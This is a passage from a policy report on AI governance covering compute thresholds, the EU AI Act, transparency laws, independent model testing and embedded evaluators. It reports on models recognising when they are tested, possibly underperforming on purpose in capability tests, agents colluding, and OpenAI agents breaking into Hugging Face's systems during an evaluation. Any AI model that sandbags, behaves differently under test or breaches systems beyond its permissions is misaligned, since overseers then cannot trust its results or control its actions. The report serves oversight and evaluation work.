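If-then commitments can fail because the test misses the ability, for reasons the next section explains. They can also fail because the company that sets the threshold decides whether a test result counts, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for outsiders to check that decision before release. The frameworks also usually lack numerical limits on risk like those that aviation and nuclear regulators use. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some and neglected others.

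A company can also rewrite its commitment. The February 2026 edition lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February, three weeks after the edition came out. In the new version, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

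The argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But competition was a large part of the reason for having a pledge, since a company without rivals would have little to gain by skipping safeguards. If a legislature writes the threshold into law, no developer can change it alone, though this doesn't make the underlying test any better or worse.

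### Compute thresholds

Legislators have mostly preferred to use training compute as the trigger, since it is easier to measure. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

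The developer does the counting and can estimate the total before training starts, so the duties can apply before anyone finds a dangerous ability. The threshold also spares small firms, because training on that scale is very expensive.

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models over time but misses some capable ones. According to the UK government's 2025 edition, the compute used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 months, whether or not the new model was dangerous. Algorithms also improve, so a later model below the threshold may have capabilities that once required compute above it.

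Developers have also found ways to improve a model after its initial training. In inference-time scaling, the model does more calculation when it answers a question, for example by working through intermediate steps. Bengio and colleagues point out that this may make thresholds based on training compute less effective, because the extra calculation happens after training.

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without sending the whole AI Act back through the legislature, which helps the rules keep pace with capabilities. Even so, a compute threshold is better for deciding which models need closer testing than for judging which ones are dangerous.

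### A framework law with a code of practice

The EU's main answer to the legislative lag is to put general duties in the AI Act and the detail in a code of practice, which the people responsible for it can revise without a new law. For example, the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. The duties begin when a developer puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Independent experts wrote the code, and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises compliance. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the Act applies to companies that place AI on the EU market wherever they are based, including American and Chinese developers.

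Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. By December 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues' list does not include Meta.

This arrangement can fail if drafters keep the wording vague to attract signatures, if companies treat the code as the most they have to do, or if the code arrives late. The Act called for a code by 2 May 2025, but the final text came out in July, about three weeks before the duties it explained began to apply.

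The dates below combine the Act's original timetable with the July 2026 changes described in The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| June 2024 | EU adopts it |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
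| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts (originally August 2027) |

The first enforcement powers over general-purpose models came a little over 63 months after the proposal, far longer than the 24 months used in the earlier calculation. Even at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months, task length would double nine times in that period, growing about 500-fold. The fast rate can't fairly be applied to the whole period because it only began in 2024.

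Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The July 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But days before the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

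The AI Office started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. These inquiries give officials evidence they could not previously demand, but it is too early to say whether they make any model safer.

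### Transparency duties

California and New York chose a lighter approach that mainly addresses the evidence lag. Their laws let developers decide how to manage risks but require them to disclose how they do so and to report when something goes wrong.

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers whose models exceed the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. This makes a previously voluntary document enforceable, but the company still writes it and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this would have required Anthropic to explain why it dropped its pledge to pause, but would not have prevented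 it from doing so.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York public broadcaster WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November.

Transparency duties are less likely than detailed rules to go badly wrong, because they require few predictions about the technology. If a feared risk never appears, the main harm is some unnecessary paperwork. The duties also give officials a basis for stricter rules later.

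A disclosure helps only if it contains something useful and a competent person reads it. At least 20 developers have published reports under a voluntary scheme that the G7 group of rich countries set up, but Bengio and colleagues found that the reports varied substantially, which makes companies hard to compare. Officials may also lack the time or technical knowledge to question what they receive. Incident reports have a further limit because they arrive after the incident. Regulators can learn from early cases of fraud or faulty medical advice, which are frequent and mostly limited, but a disaster that happens only once gives them no early cases to learn from.

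The state laws are too new to judge. Bengio and colleagues concluded this about California's law in February 2026, when it had been in force for about a month.

### Scheduled review

Another remedy is to write a review date into the law, so that nobody has to persuade a busy legislature that the subject deserves attention. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether the definitions in Senate Bill 53, including the compute threshold, still make sense. But the department can only recommend changes for the legislature to make, so a rule can remain in force for years after a review finds it outdated. Regular reviews also give interest groups repeated opportunities to reopen the parts of the law they dislike.

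The EU has shown that revision can be fast. The Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, on 19 November 2025, and the part on AI entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original Act took 38 months from proposal to adoption. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendments as the first formal set since the Act was adopted.

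The best-known result of this speed is that the duties for high-risk uses now begin 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. According to The Legal 500, the reasons given in the amending law are that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were not ready on time. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies can't count on another extension.

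Some effects of the postponement could last much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could buy a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep using it for years without it ever meeting the new requirements. Companies therefore have some incentive to launch systems before the deadline and change them little afterwards.

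The same amendments also tightened the rules by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect quickly, on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission published its package. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

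For general-purpose image tools, this ban partly updates itself. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a tool is not illegal merely because it can produce such images. The ban applies if that is the tool's purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical work and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards, such as cleaning the training data or filtering the output, must reflect the state of the art to be adequate, so developers have to keep up as filters improve, even if the law's text stays the same.

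The drawback is that developers can't be sure which filter is good enough, because the law doesn't specify one. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans, but the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027, so the rule has applied for weeks without final guidance.

### The case against regulating early

Opponents of early regulation can draw on much of this record. Their best argument is that a legislature that acts before it understands a technology will write its mistakes into law, and that laws are hard to repeal. The EU's 2021 proposal covered specific uses of AI just before general-purpose models became the main concern. EU negotiators then set a threshold for training compute shortly before developers showed how much they could improve results by using more compute when running a model. In both cases, the drafters used the best information available, but it went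 out of date, and opponents would expect that to happen again.

The burden is also heavier for small companies. A large company can pay lawyers to read the AI Act, but a firm with ten employees may have to take an engineer off the product to do it. If the rules are complicated enough, they protect companies that were already big. The EU has partly accepted this objection, since the Omnibus eases requirements for some types of business.

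Rules can also delay or prevent benefits. More than 3 million researchers use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, and the UN Panel cites work in which AI cut the labour of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings. If a rule delays a useful medical tool by a year, some patients will be worse off, and no incident database will record them. Regulators can expect a scandal if they approve a dangerous product but probably won't hear about it if they delay a good one, so they may choose caution more often than they should.

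Finally, opponents can offer an alternative, which is to make society more resilient to harm, whatever its source. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Hospitals can keep backups that work when their computers fail, software companies can fix weaknesses faster, and suppliers can check who is ordering materials that could be used to make a biological weapon. These measures help whether an attacker uses a foreign model, a stolen one or none at all. They also help against open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. A rule aimed at the developer has little effect after such a model is released.

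The risk that an early rule will fix wrong assumptions in place depends on the kind of rule. A requirement to report incidents, for example, assumes very little about which incidents will occur. Waiting also fixes assumptions in place, because companies build products, sign contracts and train staff around the practices that suit them, and may later argue that changing these would be too expensive.

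Laws on frontier models hardly affect small firms. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and California's heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. The objection is much stronger against the EU's duties for high-risk uses, which could apply to a small company that makes recruitment software. The EU has postponed those duties because the supporting standards weren't ready, and an opponent of early regulation could fairly cite that delay.

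Bengio and colleagues answer the objection about lost benefits by arguing that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption, so some regulation may speed adoption up. This is plausible for medicine, where doctors want to know that someone has checked a product, but less obvious for office software, which millions of people adopted without waiting for any regulator. There is so little evidence on how well governance instruments work that neither side can show how much harm the rules have prevented or how many good products they have delayed.

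Resilience is the alternative that meets the least opposition, and both assessments favour more of it. But hospitals and others would have to pay for backups against a risk that AI companies created. The countries that need protection most may be least able to afford it. The UN Panel warns that the global South is especially vulnerable to misuse because it has less capacity to withstand and limit harm. Resilience also takes years to build. Hospitals and software companies would need to know what new models can do before attackers have them, and at that stage the companies that built the models hold most of that knowledge.

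## Independent testing of AI systems

Most rules for advanced AI can't work without test results. Nobody can apply a capability threshold until someone has measured the capability. Anyone supervising an AI agent needs to know which mistakes it tends to make, and countries can only share a standard if they measure the same thing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI therefore counts evaluation among the key capacities for governing AI, and describes it as critically underdeveloped.

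The Panel's phrase "developer goodwill" refers to who controls the testing. Developers design most of the tests and choose most of what officials see, so an official who receives one good result cannot tell whether the company also ran three that went badly. Even if every developer were honest, outsiders would still have to take the results on trust.

The Panel published this in July 2026, and it is already a little out of date. In August the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself, so testing in Europe no longer depends only on developers' goodwill.

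### From a question to a decision

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the AI travel agent with the 50-euro rule is safe to release. Testers can't test safety directly, but they can give the agent 100 bookings to make and count how often it overspends without asking. Some of the bookings would give it a reason to break the rule, such as a cheap fare that expires in two minutes.

The testers then need enough access to at least run the agent. They will learn more if they can also read its intermediate reasoning or try a version without its usual filters.

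The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do. If the testers ask the agent once to get round its spending limit and it fails, they learn little about what a determined user could achieve in a week. In a capability test they therefore rephrase the request, add tools and allow many attempts. To measure what the agent tends to do, they instead keep conditions as close to ordinary use as they can.

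An AI agent that never overspends in 100 test bookings may still overspend in use. An agent that overspends 3% of the time would pass such a test about once in 20 tries (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so a faultless result only makes rates above 3% unlikely. At 100,000 bookings a day, a 3% rate would mean 3,000 unauthorised purchases a day. To make rates above one in 10,000 equally unlikely, testers would need about 30,000 faultless bookings.

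Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because no test can settle that. A 3% error rate may be tolerable for train tickets but not for drug doses.

### Questions that wear out

A test can go wrong as early as the choice of questions. Developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes the answers to many published tests. A model that has memorised the answers may do well on the test and badly on similar questions that were not in its training data.

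SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, had this fault and another one. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reported on an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. The auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. They also checked 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty marking that rejected correct solutions. The benchmark therefore overstated what models could do in one way and understated it in another. (The 59.4% applies only to those 138 problems, about a quarter of the set.)

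Tests also become too easy, a problem researchers call saturation. The best models now correctly answer about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, up from 36% in 2023. When several models score that high, the test can no longer show which is the most capable.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by large developers, added others from the research literature, and narrowed these down to 60 text-only tests. For each one they compared the scores of the five best models, using this index:

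S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The standard error is the size of the gap that chance alone might produce. S is close to 1 when the measured gap is much smaller than that, meaning the test no longer separates the top models, and close to 0 when the gap is much larger. For example, the best model might score 92% on a test with 2,500 questions and the fifth 90%. Under the study's default settings the standard error is 5.7 points, so R is 0.35 and S is 0.88, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth model scored 80%, S would be about 0.05.

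Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of 0.7 or more. This count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop a few very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so that 2,500 questions count as 50. Using all 2,500 lowers the index for scores of 92% and 90% from 0.88 to about 0.002, so the same test appears unsaturated. When they tried this change on their own data, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The study is therefore good evidence that some benchmarks saturate sooner than others, but weaker evidence that nearly half are already saturated.

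The UN Panel cites the study to support its statement that models score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests. The study's index measures how close the top models' scores are to each other, which is slightly different. Five models that all scored around 10% on a very hard test would also get a high index. These cases are opposites to a regulator, because models with almost perfect scores have probably mastered the task, while models that score around 10% can't do it.

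One common remedy is to keep the questions private. This makes memorisation less likely, but it doesn't make the questions harder. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, though only four of their 60 tests were private, too few to be sure. Private testing also needs some cooperation from the developer. Testers usually have to send their questions to a closed model through the company's computers, so the questions stay secret only if the company doesn't keep them. Outsiders also can't check a private test for the kind of faulty marking that the auditors found in SWE-bench Verified.

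Testers can also keep changing the test. The UN Panel describes dynamic, execution-based tests, in which a model does a task in a working computer environment instead of answering a quiz, and testers check whether it succeeded. Testers need enough access to run the model with tools, sometimes for hours. These tests cost more to build and make progress harder to track, because a higher score this year may come from a better model or an easier test.

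In the study, questions written by experts seemed to stay difficult for AI systems longer than crowdsourced ones, although the crowdsourced tests were also older. Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of a test that was still difficult. It did not stay difficult much longer, and in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 97.5% on the first version in *Claude Opus 5*.

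### What outsiders may see

A tester with an ordinary customer account can see what a model does but not how the company trained it or which warnings its staff raised. METR had more access when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is much better than reading only the published report, but reviewers who work from documents and answers may miss a problem they didn't know to ask about.

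Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Every outside organisation with access is also another target for thieves, and a more tempting one if it holds details of an unreleased model. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key giving access to public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

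Companies can also use the same reasons as an excuse to withhold information. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the information that companies most want to protect as intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks. An outsider who sees only a redacted paragraph cannot tell whether the company is protecting a trade secret or avoiding embarrassment.

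Even with full access, a small team can read only a fraction of what a large company produces. It will probably learn more about the risks it came to investigate than about those nobody suspected.

### Models that recognise tests

A test of a model's tendencies assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They then asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation served a real need or had been set up to measure the model.

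The main measure is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best. Newer models have since replaced them, so today's best models probably score higher.

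A benchmark that Joe Needham and colleagues published in 2025 had already shown that models could do this. Li and colleagues report that it used 1,000 transcripts and nine models, and that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. The two sets of results don't show a trend, because the records and questions were different.

Some of the apparent skill at recognising tests may come from the study's design. Li and colleagues found that which model had written a real-use record explained about 11% of the variation in scores. All the judges tended to find Claude's sessions more lifelike than those of GPT or Gemini models. A model can therefore look better or worse at recognising tests depending on which models' sessions are in the sample.

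The study measured only what models can recognise when asked, not whether they notice unprompted that they are being tested or behave differently when they do. Other research suggests that at least some models do behave differently. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals connected with test awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

Models also mistake real use for tests. In a smaller experiment with six of the models, the judges labelled real coding sessions as tests about half the time. If a model behaves well whenever it classifies a session as a test, frequent errors of this kind might improve its behaviour in ordinary use. But this is not a reliable safeguard, because the model could stop making this error when a task looks most real.

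The consequences are worst for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score allows a model to be released. The UN Panel warns that a model could deliberately underperform on such a test, either because a person told it to or of its own accord. Testers would then record that the model lacks a capability it actually has.

One response is to look inside the model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can search that text for signs that the model has noticed the test. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model actually produces the answer. Testers can also train a second program on the model's internal activity to detect, for instance, whether the model is being honest. This requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. Testers also have to check the detector on cases where the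 truth is already known, and there may be no such cases for a new kind of deception.

More modestly, Li and colleagues propose publishing each test's results alongside a measure of how recognisable it is as a test. A good score would then count for less if the test was easy to recognise.

### Agents, tools and groups

An agent's results depend on both the model and the set-up around it, which OpenAI calls the "harness". OpenAI explains that the harness can change how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A tester with a poor harness may conclude that a model can't do something that a customer with a better harness can get it to do. OpenAI therefore argues that an evaluation report should state exactly which claim the test was meant to support.

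The UN Panel goes further and writes that testers must evaluate the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. The AI travel agent may behave perfectly when tested with a prepaid card holding 50 euros. If a company later connects it to a corporate account and tells it to save time, the earlier test result provides very little evidence of how it will behave.

To test the deployed system, evaluators need access to the company that uses it as well as the company that built the model. A hospital or bank would have to let them examine its software and procedures. The results would be more relevant to that hospital but might not apply to another, and nobody has enough testers to cover every customer of a popular model.

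Groups of agents add risks that testers cannot find by examining one agent at a time. The UN Panel lists poor coordination, conflict and collusion. Two AI travel agents working for the same family might each obey the 50-euro rule and still book two hotels for the same night. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, so testers also have to contain the agents they test.

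### Watching models after release

Once a model is on the market, people use it in far more situations than testers could invent. The UN Panel therefore recommends continuous measurement with real users and real tasks. The richest source of data is the developer's own records, from which it can publish anonymous summaries of how people use the model. Outsiders depend on the developer for these summaries too, and there is no common standard for analysing the records while protecting users' privacy. For open-weight models, the developer may have no such records.

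Incident databases require less access to AI systems than independent testing does. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain one, and anybody can use them to learn how AI systems have failed elsewhere. However, they contain only the incidents that people notice and report. They also can't show how common a failure is without the total number of uses, since 500 incidents would be alarming among 10,000 uses but very rare among 10 billion. If the number of reports doubles, the systems may have become more dangerous, or more people may know about the database.

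A database entry seldom explains why something went wrong. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposal for investigating incidents, in which outsiders would read the agents' transcripts, interview employees and study the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. This would require almost as much access as an evaluation inside the company, and after an incident the company's lawyers would usually prefer to disclose nothing.

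### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

The UN Panel contrasts AI with the pharmaceutical and aeronautical industries, where outsiders assess a product before it reaches the public. The companies in those industries still do most of the testing themselves. Drug companies run and pay for their own clinical trials, and aircraft makers fly their own prototypes. The regulator decides what a company must prove, examines the data, inspects the sites and can keep the product off the market. Drug companies generally also have to register their trials, which makes it harder to run several and report only the best.

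For AI, this means developers could still do much of the testing but would no longer choose which results count.

Outside approval can still fail when the regulator leaves too much to the company. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do a large part of the approval work for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional inquiry found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software.

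AI lacks several things that make it possible to approve medicines and aircraft. A regulator approves a medicine for a stated disease at a stated dose, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Aircraft designers work to a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI, and present tests could not show that a system met one. Engineers can calculate how far a wing will bend, but no one can calculate from a model's billions of internal numbers whether it will help somebody make a weapon.

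The product also has to stay the same after approval. Each tablet sold contains the same drug as those in the trial, but AI developers often change their models and filters, and customers attach new tools. Clinical trials also commonly take years, while a frontier model may lose its lead within months.

Cars are a closer comparison for AI than aircraft wings are, because a car's software can detect that it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during it. The company admitted this in 2015, after researchers had measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. Europe later made road tests part of the approval process. The case suggests that regulators can cope with a product that detects tests, provided that they also measure it in normal use and can punish the manufacturer.

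Formal approval suits AI systems with a narrow purpose much better than it suits frontier models. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved several AI-based digital assistants for mental health, according to the UN Panel. For frontier models, governments could still adopt the parts of formal approval that don't depend on settled science, such as having developers declare tests in advance and show the regulator all the results.

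### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. These "embedded" evaluators are meant to see how a company trains and handles its models, which evaluators who receive only the finished product cannot see.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR had begun by 15 October. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these in public without revealing the redacted material.

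That last right is valuable because it lets readers know that the two sides disagree. It was also not guaranteed, since Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. The company is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier.

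The choice of Accenture, a large consulting firm, raises a separate concern about its financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may do the job well, but it has more to lose from an unfavourable report than METR does.

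OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines them with Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Access had begun by 15 October 2026 |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological part of the August risk report | Under way in October |
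| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Evaluate models and try to break their safeguards | Early stage in October |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Look for models that work against their developer's controls | Four-month pilot announced |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Check how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six-week pilot announced |
| METR | OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring in the largest training run of its kind at OpenAI | Agreement announced |
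| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models during training | Agreement announced |

Alignment here means that a model acts as its developer intends. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish its findings.

Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will have far less access than an employee in its pilot at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published by Apollo, explains that six of its staff will work within OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the details. Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual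 property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, though OpenAI may limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes.

Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers will be able to tell whether it looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He is right on the published terms. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent on one set of internal tests. This work is a useful check on whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation, but it does not cover the whole company. The pilots may lead to something larger, and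 OpenAI has said that more will follow.

All these arrangements are voluntary. The companies choose their evaluators and could end the evaluators' access when the agreements run out, and a developer that expects poor results has the strongest reason to do so.

OpenAI links its pilots to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which US President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which could allow a company to use an auditor alone. An evaluator tests whether a model is dangerous, but an auditor may only check whether the company followed its own procedures, so a company could pass an audit with a dangerous model.

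NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable either, although Trump called it "morally binding".

Some US states have turned to legislation. Illinois has an audit law, and California has a registry of auditors. A legal duty to undergo an audit would bind developers that had made no promises or no longer wanted to keep them. A registry can help companies and officials find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't by itself require developers to hire one.

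## Paying for safety research and for ways to check compliance

Calls for more money for AI safety research usually cover two kinds of work. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. For the AI travel agent with the 50-euro rule, it might mean finding a way to train the agent to keep to the limit even when a cheap fare is about to expire. Compliance verification lets outsiders check whether a developer or a state has kept a rule. For the travel agent, this might be a spending log that the company running the agent can't alter.

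Safety research and compliance checking can each succeed without the other. A company may have a very safe agent but no way to prove it, or it may keep a perfect log of an agent that overspends every day. Companies have a commercial reason to make agents safer, because customers dislike agents that waste their money. They have much less reason to pay for tools that could expose their own violations, so governments will probably have to fund most of those tools.

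### Who has asked for how much

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the institutions that should provide independent assessments as "embryonic". It writes that closing the gaps it found requires "sustained investment" in countries' own ability to shape, evaluate and use AI, but does not say how much.

Scientists without such a mandate have been more specific. IDAIS (2023), the first joint statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety. It also called on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, made a similar request to major technology companies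 and public funders. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the dialogue and co-wrote the paper, so the two requests are not independent.

The *Science* version is easier to satisfy because more work counts towards it. It covers "ethical use" as well as safety, and includes research on reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. Bengio and colleagues do not calculate what this research would cost. They describe a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but a company that met the target could still spend twice as much on capabilities as on safety. The figure therefore makes more sense as a demand for a large change in priorities than as an estimate of what safety requires.

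OpenAI made a smaller promise in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on keeping superintelligent AI under control, spread over four years. The amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI's computing power grew. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of this year's total will be 2.5% of the total in three years. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team that was to lead the work. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

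### What companies, governments and donors spend

There is no audited total for spending on AI safety research, and the available estimates count different things. Bengio and colleagues, writing in *Science*, cited estimates that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Counting publications misses research that companies don't publish, and gives a student's first paper the same weight as a report on a very expensive experiment.

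*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, uses a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies to suggest that everyone working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, an online wiki page, estimates that there are 2,000 to 3,500 full-time safety researchers worldwide, costing $550 million to $1.3 billion. This estimate includes universities and independent research organisations as well as companies, which may explain part of the difference. It excludes a further 2,000 to 5,000 people who work on related problems. The figures are unaudited and appear to cover pay but not computing power.

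Philanthropic and public funding is smaller. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research Allocation Model* estimates that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, gives $50–80 million a year in AI safety grants. This can't be added to the previous figure because grants pay some of the same salaries. The British government provided an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, but that money was for much more than safety research.

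A rough calculation shows how far this is from a third. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says that AI investment this year is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. The 30th-largest economy produces about $500 billion a year. Most AI investment goes into data centres, which also serve customers, so the calculation assumes only a tenth of it is R&D.

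| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2026 | $500 billion | GDP of roughly the 30th-largest economy |
| AI R&D | $50 billion | Assumed to be 10% of investment |
| One-third target | $16.7 billion | $50 billion ÷ 3 |
| Current safety research | $0.55–1.3 billion | EA Crux Project's estimate |

On these assumptions, safety receives between 1.1% and 2.6% of R&D spending and would need 13 to 30 times as much to reach a third. If R&D is only 5% of investment, safety would need 6 to 15 times as much. Present safety spending would meet the target only if R&D were less than 1% of investment, which is hard to believe. A more serious uncertainty is that the estimate of current safety spending leaves out the cost of computing power, and including it could raise the estimate considerably.

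### Who would give up computing power

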